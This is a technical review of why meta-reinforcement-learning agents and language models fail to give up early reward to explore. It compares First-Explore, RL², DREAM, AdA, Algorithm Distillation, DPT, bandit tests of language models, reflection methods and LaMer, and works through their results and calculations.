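A newly initialised network acts more or less at random. If it finds something valuable in the first episode, it probably won't return to it in the second. Trials with exploration therefore yield less reward than trials without, and the updates make exploratory actions less probable. Once the agent stops exploring, it has nothing useful in memory, so it can't practise using information, and exploration still doesn't increase its reward. More training doesn't help, because the training data come from the agent's own behaviour.

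A small case puts a number on "reliably enough". Suppose that an unfamiliar object is worth a random amount between −4 and 2 points, which stays the same throughout a trial of ten episodes. With probability one-third the object is good and gives 1 point on average. Otherwise it is bad and gives −2 on average. The first visit therefore loses 1 point on average. If the agent returns to a good object with probability *p* in each of the nine remaining episodes, and to a bad one with probability *q*, the decision to look changes the expected trial return by

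$$-1+9\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\,p\cdot 1-\tfrac{2}{3}\,q\cdot 2\right)=-1+3p-12q$$

An agent that never returns to bad objects gains from exploring only if it returns to good ones more than a third of the time, a threshold Norman and Clune derive for one of their test domains. The term in *q* extends their calculation to agents that also return to bad objects. Even an agent that always returns to good objects loses by exploring if it returns to bad ones more than a sixth of the time. An untrained agent that ignores an object's value (so that *p* = *q*) does worse the more often it returns. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to make the first visit, although it can learn to tell good objects from bad ones only from trials that include that visit.

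### Three test domains

Norman and Clune tested this account on three kinds of task. They compared their method, First-Explore, with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, which adds a bonus for visiting novel states and fades it out during training. For two of the tasks, they also built versions in which exploring does not require giving up immediate reward. The table gives the meta-RL methods' average trial returns over five training runs.

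| Method | Bandit, safe arm gives 0.5 | Bandit, safe arm gives 0 | Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |
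| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – | – |

**Bandits with one fixed arm.** The agent has ten arms and 100 pulls. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has its own average reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual rewards vary around that average. Trying an unknown arm therefore gives 0.5 less than arm 1 on average. But the best of the nine averages about 1.5 (by calculation), so an agent that finds it early and keeps pulling it earns far more than the 50 it would get from arm 1 alone.

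Four of the five RL² runs learned to pull arm 1 every time, each earning a return of exactly 50. The fifth must have earned about 80, given the reported mean. First-Explore gave up reward for roughly ten pulls and then switched sharply to a nearly optimal arm.

Norman and Clune then cut arm 1's payout to 0. No policy can earn more in this version than in the original, yet RL²'s return doubled to 117.9. This is their best evidence, because it compares RL² on two tasks that differ only in the safe payout. They also tuned the training settings separately for each version, so poorly chosen settings are an unlikely explanation. VariBAD and HyperX did badly on both versions, and Norman and Clune left them out of this comparison.

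In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves through a nine-by-nine grid with eight objects of the kind described above. It sees only its own coordinates, and each trial has ten episodes of nine steps. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. HyperX moved more, but mostly over squares it had already visited, and it failed to use what it found.

First-Explore explored for two episodes before exploiting. Its return of 2.0 is higher than 1.78, the most an agent could average by exploring perfectly for one episode and then only exploiting what it had found.

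When Norman and Clune raised the lowest object value from −4 to 0, all three comparison methods moved around and earned substantial reward. This control is less informative than the bandit because it makes every object worth visiting, so an agent can do well without weighing a loss against a later gain.

**Ray Maze.** Here the agent finds its way through a random maze using 15 distance measurements, which also identify goal locations. Each of the three goals has a 30% chance of giving 1 point and otherwise loses 1 point. The agent can't tell which by looking, and only the first goal it reaches in an episode counts. With four episodes, visiting an unknown goal first changes the expected return by

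$$-0.4+3\times 0.3=0.5$$

if the agent always returns to a good goal and avoids a bad one. If the first goal is bad, trying another in the second episode is still worth 0.2 points, which brings the optimum to 0.64.

In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD earned 0 in every evaluation of all five runs, because they learned to turn on the spot and never reached a goal. Four of the five HyperX runs also hardly moved. First-Explore scored 0.47. This is below the optimum, but an agent that always tries one goal in the first episode and then only exploits could average at most 0.5. Ray Maze has no version without the early loss, so this result doesn't isolate the cause as the bandit result does.

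### Could something else explain the refusals?

First-Explore uses a transformer and a training procedure of its own, and it scored higher than the other methods even on the tasks without an early loss. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than how it handles early losses, so the gap between methods probably overstates the effect of the early loss.

Short training probably doesn't explain why these agents refuse the early loss. In the treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD settled on standing still almost immediately. HyperX's reward rose slowly towards zero, but only because the agent moved less as its novelty bonus faded. Norman and Clune saw the same pattern when they trained HyperX for a tenth of the usual time and for ten times the usual time.

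Discounting is harder to rule out. The threshold of three return visits assumes that later episodes count in full. If each visit comes at the same point in its episode, a discount factor of 0.95 per step makes the nine possible return visits worth about 1.7 undiscounted ones. Refusing to explore would then maximize the training objective, and exploring would be worthwhile only at a discount factor above about 0.97. Norman and Clune ran the comparison methods with the default grid-world settings from the published code. They tried other settings without improvement but do not say whether they varied the discount factor.

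Two milder versions of the treasure rooms help test whether discounting explains the refusal. With the lowest object value at about −2.8, exploring is worthwhile only with more than one return visit, and at about −3.5 only with more than two. In the mildest version, exploring would be optimal at any discount factor above about 0.93, yet RL² earned only 0.4 points and VariBAD 0.7, while First-Explore earned 4.4. A low discount factor could explain the refusal in the original version, but it would have to be very low to explain the refusal in the mildest.

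### Training exploration separately

First-Explore avoids the failure by training separate explore and exploit policies instead of one policy that maximises trial return. The two policies share a transformer and differ only in the final layer. They alternate, with the explore policy playing one episode and the exploit policy then playing one using the memory of earlier exploration. Only the explore policy's episodes are added to that memory.

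Training then selects episodes to imitate. An exploit episode is selected if its return equals or exceeds the best exploit return so far in the trial. An explore episode is selected if the exploit episode after it sets a new best. A copy of each policy learns to reproduce the selected episodes and periodically replaces the original. The reward from an explore episode doesn't affect whether it is selected, so a loss during exploration doesn't train the explore policy to avoid exploring.

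After training, Norman and Clune combine the policies without changing their weights. In a trial of *n* episodes, they explore for the first *k* and exploit for the remaining *n* − *k*. They try different values of *k* and keep the one with the highest average trial return.

The procedure gets high returns from early sacrifice, but neither policy learns when a sacrifice is worth making. Only the search over *k* compares the early loss with the later gain, and it does so once for the whole distribution of tasks. As with free episodes, the explore policy learns only to disregard its own reward. Norman and Clune warn that it could be unsafe where mistakes do real damage. Free episodes pose the same risk in the robot cook example from Beck and colleagues' survey.

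The method also assumes that one switching point suits every task, and that each exploratory episode can be judged by the next exploit episode. The second assumption can lead to poor plans. For example, suppose a surveyor has four days to cover a plain and starts from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as surveying one quadrant, but on later days the surveyor has to cross the spiral's old ground again. Training an explore policy only on the next result does not favour the quadrant over the spiral.

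*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) had already described a closely related "chicken-and-egg problem" when Norman and Clune called the failure previously unrecognised. Learning to explore requires an agent that can use what it finds, but learning to use those findings requires an agent that explores. If the agent obtains useful information but then acts badly on it, it learns from the low reward not to seek that information again.

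In Liu and colleagues' setting, however, reward in the exploration episode does not count, so exploring loses no reward. The agent avoids it only because its estimates of later reward are still poor. In their simplest example, one exploratory action reveals the task and all the others reveal nothing. A tabular version of RL² tries the revealing action only occasionally until it has learned how to use what that action reveals. It eventually learns, but needs many more samples than their method, DREAM. In Norman and Clune's tasks, exploring also loses reward, which discourages it from the start.

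DREAM breaks the circle by giving each training task a label, the problem ID. An encoder turns the label μ into a code *z*, and an exploitation policy learns to act from that code without having to explore. Both train on

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(z;\mu)\big]-\lambda\,I(z;\mu)$$

where *V* is the expected return and *I* measures how much information the code carries about the label. The penalty strips out whatever doesn't help the agent earn reward. If the tasks are kitchens, the code should keep the location of the ingredients and drop the colour of the walls.

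The exploration policy then learns to recover the code from experience. A decoder *q* estimates how probable the correct code is, given the exploration so far, and each step earns the improvement in that estimate minus a small penalty *c* for taking another step:

$$r_t^{\text{exp}}=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\frac{q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})}{q(z\mid\tau_{:t})}\right]-c$$

Here τ is the record of the exploration episode up to the given step. The reward does not depend on how well the agent currently exploits, so poor exploitation cannot lower the reward for good exploration. At test time there is no useful label, so the decoder supplies the code instead.

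Liu and colleagues prove that their method, DREAM, can match the return of an agent that knows the task from the start. The proof requires sufficiently expressive networks, an exploration episode long enough to reveal everything relevant, and an environment in which no early action permanently blocks access to that information. They report near-optimal returns even in some environments that don't meet the last condition. Across their benchmarks, which include navigation from 3D images, DREAM's returns were 90% higher than those of earlier methods. Those methods included E-RL², which ignores reward during exploration, so removing the penalty for exploring does not by itself solve the learning problem.

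Norman and Clune object that DREAM must learn separately what each label means, so it may struggle when every training task is new. First-Explore needs no labels. Neither method trains an agent to decide whether information is worth the reward lost in getting it.

### A large agent that may never have faced the choice

Large-scale training might have overcome the problem without any such separation. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained AdA, a transformer agent with up to 533 million weights, in essentially the RL² way. (They call an episode a "trial" and a trial an "episode".)

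AdA acts in simulated 3D worlds with hidden rules. Bringing two objects together may produce the one it needs or destroy them, depending on the pair. The agent earns reward for every moment the goal is satisfied. Each training trial contained one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds. An automatic curriculum favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

On over 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar test tasks, AdA scored higher in its last episode when it was given more episodes. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. Agents trained on at most six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. Raising the training maximum to 24 and lengthening the agents' memory let them keep improving in trials of over half an hour.

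These results show fast learning within a trial, but a last-episode score doesn't measure what the agent gave up earlier. Norman and Clune write that AdA's developers "note that their agent always maximized current episode return". The AdA paper makes a weaker claim. Bauer and colleagues compared first-episode scores in one-episode and eight-episode trials and found almost identical distributions. AdA receives the number of remaining episodes as an input, so it could have explored more when more episodes were left, but if it did, the exploration didn't noticeably lower its first-episode score.

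Two comparisons together suggest that AdA gave up little or no first-episode reward on average. The equal scores alone could have come from exploring too much in both cases, but AdA's score in one-episode trials also matched that of an agent trained only on such trials. Losses on a few tasks could still be hidden in the overall distribution.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may be optimal for these tasks, or may come from a limitation of training, since a discount factor below 1 could make the agent short-sighted. The first explanation is plausible because, when nothing earns reward until the agent discovers the hidden rule, searching for it is the best plan for the first episode too, as in the original maze experiment.

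At least one of the hand-designed tasks, "Crafting tree, hidden shortcut", might distinguish between the two readings. Its visible rules already let the agent make the goal object, but a hidden rule allows a faster method. Searching for that rule takes time away from a method that works, as inspecting the side passage does in the maze. Comparing first-episode behaviour on this task in short and long trials would test for early sacrifice more directly than the average over all tasks does.

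### Why some agents learn the sacrifice anyway

Some agents trained on trial reward do learn to accept the early loss. Wang and colleagues' network learned to give up early reward in the eleven-armed bandit without a separate explore policy, and Lange and Sprekeler's agents learned to try their risky arm when the benefit was well above the break-even point.

Wang and colleagues may have succeeded partly because their trials were short. In a five-pull trial, the agent can start earning reward from the information on the next pull. It has to remember one payout for four steps, whereas in the treasure rooms it has to find its way back to a location in later episodes.

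Deterministic payouts may also have helped, because they lower the reliability needed for the informative pull to be worthwhile. Compared with guessing among the ordinary arms, and at the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used, it raises the return once the network hits the target on about 19% of later pulls. Random guessing already hits it 10% of the time, so a slight improvement in using the payout is enough to turn the updates in favour of exploring. (Both the threshold and the comparison are calculated from the payoffs.)

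Another possible explanation is the entropy bonus that Wang and colleagues faded out during training. But HyperX's novelty bonus also fades to zero, and HyperX failed in the treasure rooms and almost always failed in Ray Maze, so a temporary bonus is not always enough. It may work only if the agent learns to use the information before the bonus disappears, which is easier with five pulls than with ten episodes in a grid.

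None of these explanations is established, because nobody has varied the three features one at a time on the same task. Kuo and colleagues' RL² agent further complicates them, since it accepted the early loss on a similar bandit without learning to use the information reliably. A direct test would train Wang and colleagues' network in three separate experiments, one without the entropy bonus, one with longer trials and one with noise added to the informative payout. To test Norman and Clune's explanation, that agents refuse the loss because they cannot yet exploit what they find, researchers could start the same network with weights that already let it use the payout. If the explanation is right, the network should learn to accept the loss.

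## How language models explore without multi-episode training

Unlike the networks in Norman and Clune's experiments, a pretrained language model can often use information in its context before any further training, so gathering information might already help it. To tell what multi-episode training adds, researchers need to know how such a model behaves over repeated attempts without that training.

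An agent can learn to improve within a context without being trained on trial return. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes reinforcement pretraining, which includes RL², from supervised pretraining, which trains a network to predict actions supplied to it. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer both use supervised pretraining, and they produce agents that explore without having learned that exploring raises reward.

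### Copying a learner, early failures included

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first random attempts to its last competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the record up to that point, by minimising

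$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where *n* numbers the tasks, *h* is the history and *o* is the current observation. The context spans several episodes, so to predict well the transformer has to infer how far the learner has progressed and how it will improve next. On a new task, with its weights fixed, the transformer continues the same pattern using its own experience.

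Rewards appear in the history, but the training loss doesn't add them up, so an action that achieved nothing counts as much as one that reached the goal. If the original learner acted at random in its early episodes, the transformer lowers its loss by doing the same. Its returns then start low and rise, as they would for an agent that gives up early reward to learn something, although nothing in training balanced the reward lost early against the reward gained later. The transformer also has no input for the number of episodes remaining, so it would act at random even if only one episode remained.

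A control experiment supports this reading. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer only on expert behaviour, it failed to explore or improve on most tasks, because its training data lacked the poor early episodes that had served as examples of exploring. In another experiment, they kept only every tenth episode of each history, so a learner that wandered for 100 episodes appeared to wander for ten. The resulting transformer needed less experience to learn new tasks than the original algorithm did.

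The method works well on tasks with a hidden goal. In small dark rooms, it matched the final performance of an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps, and in a 3D water maze it came within 13%. It needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. A transformer can also learn to trade early reward for exploration by imitating an algorithm designed to do so. Laskin and colleagues trained one on the recorded choices of UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertain arms, in a ten-armed bandit, and the transformer learned to explore.

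### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learner's actual choices with the right answers. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a state *s* and a set *D* of past interactions with a task, and learns to predict the optimal action in that state. The researchers know each training task, so they can supply the optimal action, but the network has to infer it from *D*. The best it can do is match the odds:

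$$M_\theta(a\mid s,D)\approx P(a\text{ is optimal}\mid s,D)$$

In their five-armed bandits, each arm is best in a fifth of tasks, so with no data the network should give each arm a probability of 20%. At test time, DPT draws its action from the network's probabilities, which amounts to Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for a network that fits its training distribution exactly, although Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that real transformers fall short of this. On new bandits, DPT did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling.

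Unlike Algorithm Distillation, DPT does not learn to imitate the algorithm that collected its data. Lee and colleagues prove that two data-collecting algorithms lead to the same predictions if both choose actions based only on what they have observed and both cover the same possibilities. On bandits with related arms, DPT beat the version of Thompson sampling that had supplied its data, because it learned how the arms were related and the sampler did not use that relation.

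DPT's early choices vary because its prediction of the best action is uncertain, but it does not choose actions for the information they provide. Like the imitators of informed experts that Ortega and colleagues describe, it would never pull the informative arm in the eleven-armed bandit. DPT did reach a higher final return than RL² in a ten-by-ten dark room, but neither that task nor the original maze requires giving up early reward. The RL² agent also had only four episodes to adapt, while the test ran for 40.

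### GPT-4 and the five buttons

General-purpose language models learn mainly from text, which contains many accounts of people learning by trial and error. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training is enough to make a model explore. They described a bandit in the prompt, stated how many rounds it would last, and added the results so far before each choice. In the harder version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly over 100 rounds.

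The models failed in two ways. In a suffix failure, the model permanently stops choosing the best arm. In a uniform-like failure, it chooses all the arms about equally often and never settles on the best one. The table shows suffix failures that lasted for at least the second half of a run. Evenness is the share of rounds spent on the least-chosen arm, multiplied by five, so that 1 means equal use of all arms. Median reward ranges from 0 for the worse arms to 1 for the best.

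| Agent, 100 rounds | Suffix failures | Evenness | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Greedy choice | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answers with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt had the highest median reward in the table, even though it abandoned the best arm in half of its runs. In some runs it found that arm almost at once and stayed with it, and over 100 rounds the high reward from those runs obscured the poor results in the others. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs had suffix failures, and total reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms. A short test of reward can therefore miss a serious failure to explore. These percentages are rough, since each GPT-4 prompt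 had only ten runs at 100 rounds.

The successful prompt included a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, the average payout of each arm instead of a list of results, and a reminder at the end to reason step by step. Without that reminder, three of ten GPT-4 runs had suffix failures. In a longer test with 40 runs of 200 rounds, replacing the averages with the raw list raised suffix failures from 3% to 12%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that in more complex tasks, designing such a summary would itself be hard.

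*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also found that models often settled on worse arms early unless the prompt told them to explore. Part of the problem may therefore be that models can explore but do not recognise when they should.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, tried giving models more direct help on bandits with five or 20 arms and on a film-recommendation task. UCB scores each arm by adding its average payout to a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often:

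$$\hat\mu_t(a)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here *N* is the number of times the agent has chosen the arm, and α sets the size of the bonus. Nie and colleagues put each arm's estimated reward and bonus in the prompt. A model then only has to add them and pick the largest total, so a good score is weak evidence that it would explore unaided. They also fine-tuned models on UCB's choices, a form of Algorithm Distillation. This brought Gemini 1.5 Flash, a relatively small model, close to UCB's performance on film recommendation.

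Their bandits presented the arms either as videos with meaningless two-letter names or as items of clothing with descriptive names. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) argues that a model's prior associations bias how it explores, so this choice may matter.

### Greedy choices, and what training does to them

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of these failures in three sizes of Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. On ten-armed bandits with 50 pulls, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average with written reasoning, and the larger two tried 65%. Choosing at random would cover over 99% (by calculation). The models stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls and stayed with the best arm they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25% of the arms.

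The smallest model also tended to copy frequent actions. When Schmied and colleagues filled its context with repetitions of one action, it chose that action 96% of the time, even when the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but mostly chose greedily instead. The researchers suspect that the copying comes from supervised pretraining, which trains a model to continue whatever pattern it sees.

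The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but they still chose the greedy action in 64% of those cases. A model's written explanation of why it should explore is therefore poor evidence that it will explore.

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on bandits, and the models explored more but remained suboptimal. Each pull was credited with the rewards from the rest of the run, which amounts to training on trial return if each pull counts as an episode. The result therefore doesn't show how models explore without multi-episode training.

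*When Greedy Wins* (2025) found less encouraging results from bandit training. Over 300 rounds, trained models with seven billion weights lost less reward than the pretrained model but had more suffix failures. The two results are compatible, since Jedor and colleagues' greedy rule can also combine low average losses with occasional permanent mistakes.

Training on ordinary task reward can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed models in text-based environments without a task and measured what share of a set of checkpoints they discovered. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5%. After training with GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, to complete tasks, it found 18.8%. One possible explanation is that the reward for completing a task gives a model no incentive to learn about anything else.

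### Reasoning models and newer agents

Longer reasoning helps models explore on some tasks. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) separates random exploration from directed exploration, which favours options whose value is uncertain. When models produced a reasoning trace before answering, they used more directed exploration and lost less reward. On a two-armed bandit with fixed payout rates, some reasoning models, especially Gemini, behaved much like people. On a four-armed bandit whose payouts changed over time, even reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration.

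*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides an agent's missed reward into the part caused by poor exploration and the part caused by poor use of what it found. Most of the models it tested explored no better than an agent acting at random. Mistral Large, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did better. But poor use of what it found accounted for most of Mistral Large's missed reward, 75% in one setting and 62% in another. On Norman and Clune's account, if a model uses its findings poorly, training it on trial return may at first teach it to explore less.

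Later models still commit to one option early. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), GPT-5 models did worse than simple explore-then-exploit methods and gained little from a larger budget of attempts. They improved when the researchers split the same budget into independent threads or periodically summarised the history. Independent threads force the model to start afresh, so the extra variety comes from the researchers' design, not from the model deciding to explore. The model also can't use what it finds in one thread in any other.

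Language models show the same pattern when they choose between other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language-model agent chose which of two peers to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds, over 30 runs. UCB mostly chose the better peer. The language models usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, even though it was often the worse one.

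The most recent test, *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026), gave five models a limited number of noisy measurements. The models included Opus 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out in September. Opus 4.7 spent about 75% of its measurements re-testing options. Some re-testing is sensible when results are noisy, and the prompt did not mention measurement error. But Opus 4.7's exploration loss was 1.02 and its selection loss was 0.12, so its main problem was what it chose to measure. All five models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with more reasoning.

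These results are an imperfect baseline for commercial models, because developers do not publish full training details and some of the models may have been trained across several linked attempts. The tests also give stronger evidence of failure than of success, because standard bandits, unlike the eleven-armed one, have no informative arm.

### Written reflections between attempts

*Reflexion* (2023) gives a language model memory carryover between episodes without changing its weights. A summary of the feedback from one attempt goes into the prompt for the next. *MAR* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop with three roles, all of which a language model can play:

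1. An actor attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the result, if only as a success or failure.
3. After a failure, a self-reflector writes down what went wrong and how to do better.
4. The actor tries again with all the reflections so far in its context.

Over 12 rounds, this raised success on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. The gains were 20 points on a question-answering test and up to 11 on a programming test.

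The reflections carry information forward, but nothing in the procedure rewards the actor for collecting it. In the maze, an agent that reached the target by a roundabout route would have succeeded, so it would write no reflection and the side passage would remain unexplored. If it failed, its notes might include something useful about the layout, but only as a by-product of trying to reach the target. A capable model that knows it has more attempts might still decide to look around first. Reflexion allows the model to give up early reward but gives it no incentive to do so. This makes such prompting a natural baseline for agents trained over several episodes.

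Language models can also improve from numerical feedback alone. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put all of a model's earlier answers and their scores into its next prompt, and the answers got better as the record grew. The answers improved even when the same model supplied the scores. As in the maze, improvement alone doesn't show that the model gave up early reward for later reward.

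Reflection may sometimes contribute little. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models produce new test items under a set of rules, reflect on their failures and try again. The models improved only modestly and often broke the same rules again, even after stating the right rule in their reflections ("do not copy", for example). The paper attributes the improvement largely to chance, since any second attempt occasionally succeeds. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models. However, the task gave weak external feedback, and *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) notes that reflection helps most on questions that a model usually gets wrong at first, and when something outside the model can check the answer.

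*Reflect, Retry, Reward* also trains models to reflect better. After a failed first attempt, the model writes a reflection and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards the reflection. This assigns credit across attempts, but only to the reflection, not to the earlier actions that produced the information in it. The model can therefore learn to make better use of informative failures without learning to seek them out.

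## Training language models on several episodes of the same task

LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, assigns credit to both the actions in a failed attempt and the reflection on it, whereas *Reflect, Retry, Reward* assigns credit only to the reflection. LaMer works much like RL², but it carries information between episodes in the context window instead of a recurrent hidden state.

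### How LaMer trains an agent

1. The agent attempts a task with nothing in its memory.
2. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
3. If it fails, a prompt tells it so and asks it to write down what went wrong and a better plan.
4. The environment returns to exactly the same initial state, and the agent tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt. A trial has at most three attempts.
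5. After several trials on the same task, training updates the weights.

The credit for an action at step *k* of attempt *i* is

$$G_{i,k}=\underbrace{\sum_{k'=k}^{T}\gamma^{\,k'-k}\,r_{i,k'}}_{\text{rest of this attempt}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}\beta^{\,j-i}\,g_j}_{\text{later attempts}}$$

where *g*ⱼ is the return of attempt *j* counted from its first step, γ is the discount within an attempt and β is the cross-episode discount, normally 0.6. Success earns 10 points and failure earns 0. Leaving γ aside, an action in a failed first attempt gets 6 points of credit if the second attempt succeeds, and 3.6 if only the third does. Training also rewards each reflection with what the agent earns on the next attempt.

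The main experiments used Qwen3-4B with its extended reasoning switched off. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with others on the same task, and each action with others taken from the same state. LaMer also uses GiGPO to update its weights, so the two agents differ mainly in whether training links their attempts. For each task, the baseline made 24 independent attempts per update, while LaMer ran eight trials of up to three attempts each, or at most 24 in total. At the MineSweeper success rates below, LaMer's eight trials would use about 15 attempts (by calculation), so its advantage does not come from making more attempts.

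### First attempts and later ones

Three of the test environments were MineSweeper, Webshop and Sokoban. In MineSweeper, the agent opens cells on a six-by-six board with three hidden mines, and opening a mine ends the attempt. Webshop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The percentages in the table are pass@k, the share of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of tasks failed on the first attempt that the agent solved on the second.

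| Task | Agent | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | Failures put right on second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 40% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 6% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 52% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 5% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 17% |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 3% |

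After three attempts, LaMer leads by about 19 points on MineSweeper, 14 on Webshop and 12 on Sokoban. (The paper's abstract gives the MineSweeper and Webshop gains the wrong way round.)

Part of this lead comes from the test conditions. The GiGPO agent had no memory of its earlier attempts, and training had made it repetitive, so its second attempt was usually the same as its first. With the same kind of memory as LaMer, its success rate within three attempts rose to 60.4% on MineSweeper and 47.9% on Sokoban, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop. LaMer leads this fairer baseline by 14 points on MineSweeper, 15 on Webshop and 8 on Sokoban.

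Memory and reflection helped a model of this size very little without training. Prompted with Reflexion, the untrained Qwen3-4B solved 5.5% of MineSweeper boards on its first attempt and 9.8% within three attempts.

In MineSweeper, the mines stay in place between attempts, so an agent that hits one can avoid it on the next attempt. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so a failed attempt reveals no hidden information. LaMer's successes on later Sokoban attempts must therefore come from better planning or from trying something different.

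### Whether the weaker first attempts are a sacrifice

LaMer's first attempts scored 7.9 points lower than GiGPO's on MineSweeper and 5.6 points lower on Webshop. This looks like giving up early reward for later reward, and *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* interprets the overall pattern as a sign that the agent learned to explore in early attempts. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats this interpretation as fact.

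The training objective does favour the pattern. If a success is worth 1 and *p*ₖ is the share of tasks solved within *k* attempts, the average return of a trial is

$$p_1+\beta\,(p_2-p_1)+\beta^2\,(p_3-p_2)$$

again leaving aside the discount within attempts. On MineSweeper, LaMer's results are worth more than GiGPO's once β is above about 0.36, and on Webshop once it is above about 0.33. At the value used in training, 0.6, LaMer's MineSweeper results are worth 0.60 and GiGPO's 0.54. So the loss on the first attempt is one that the objective would accept. It doesn't follow that the objective caused it.

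Since a trial ends at the first success, the agent is never paid for failing as such. A certain success now is worth 10 points, and a certain success on the next attempt only 6. The most an agent can gain from is accepting a lower chance of success now in return for a better chance later. Suppose that it has the same probability *p* of success on every attempt and learns nothing from failure, but could instead spend its first attempt purely on looking around, fail for certain, and then succeed on the second. Looking around earns 0.6 of a success, and just trying earns

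$$p+0.6\,p(1-p)+0.36\,p(1-p)^2$$

so looking around is the better plan only if *p* is below about 40%. An agent that is already fairly good at a task has little reason to explore it under this objective.

Two other differences in training could each explain the drop in first-attempt performance, even if LaMer wasn't giving up early reward for later reward. In each update, the baseline trained on 24 first attempts per task, while LaMer trained on eight and used the rest of its experience for second and third attempts. LaMer's four-billion-parameter model also had to learn to write reflections and follow them.

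Results from another model count against the sacrifice reading too. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LaMer was *better* than GiGPO on first attempts, by 47.7% to 39.1% on MineSweeper and 17.6% to 5.9% on Sokoban. Within three attempts it reached 65.6% against 42.2%, and 20.3% against 6.3%. Most of the Sokoban lead was therefore there on the first attempt, which suggests that LaMer trained this model better in general, not just that it taught the model to use retries. (The comparison does not include Webshop.)

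If the drop is a learned sacrifice, the agent probably makes it out of habit rather than by working out whether later attempts will make up for it. LaMer's prompt for a first attempt describes the task and the goal but doesn't mention that more attempts may follow, so the agent can't behave differently when it has only one attempt. Someone who deployed the Webshop agent for a single purchase would get the 67.8%, not GiGPO's 73.4%.

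A good control would keep LaMer's trials, memory and reflections unchanged but set β to zero for the actions, so that they get no credit for later attempts. If that credit causes the drop in first-attempt performance, first attempts should recover. If they stay as weak, the cause lies elsewhere in the training.

### What the ablations say about credit and memory

The researchers tried several values of β. Success within three attempts was highest at intermediate values, such as 0.6, on Sokoban and Webshop, and at a larger value, such as 0.9, on MineSweeper. They interpret this as a balance between immediate and long-term reward, with MineSweeper benefiting more from exploration.

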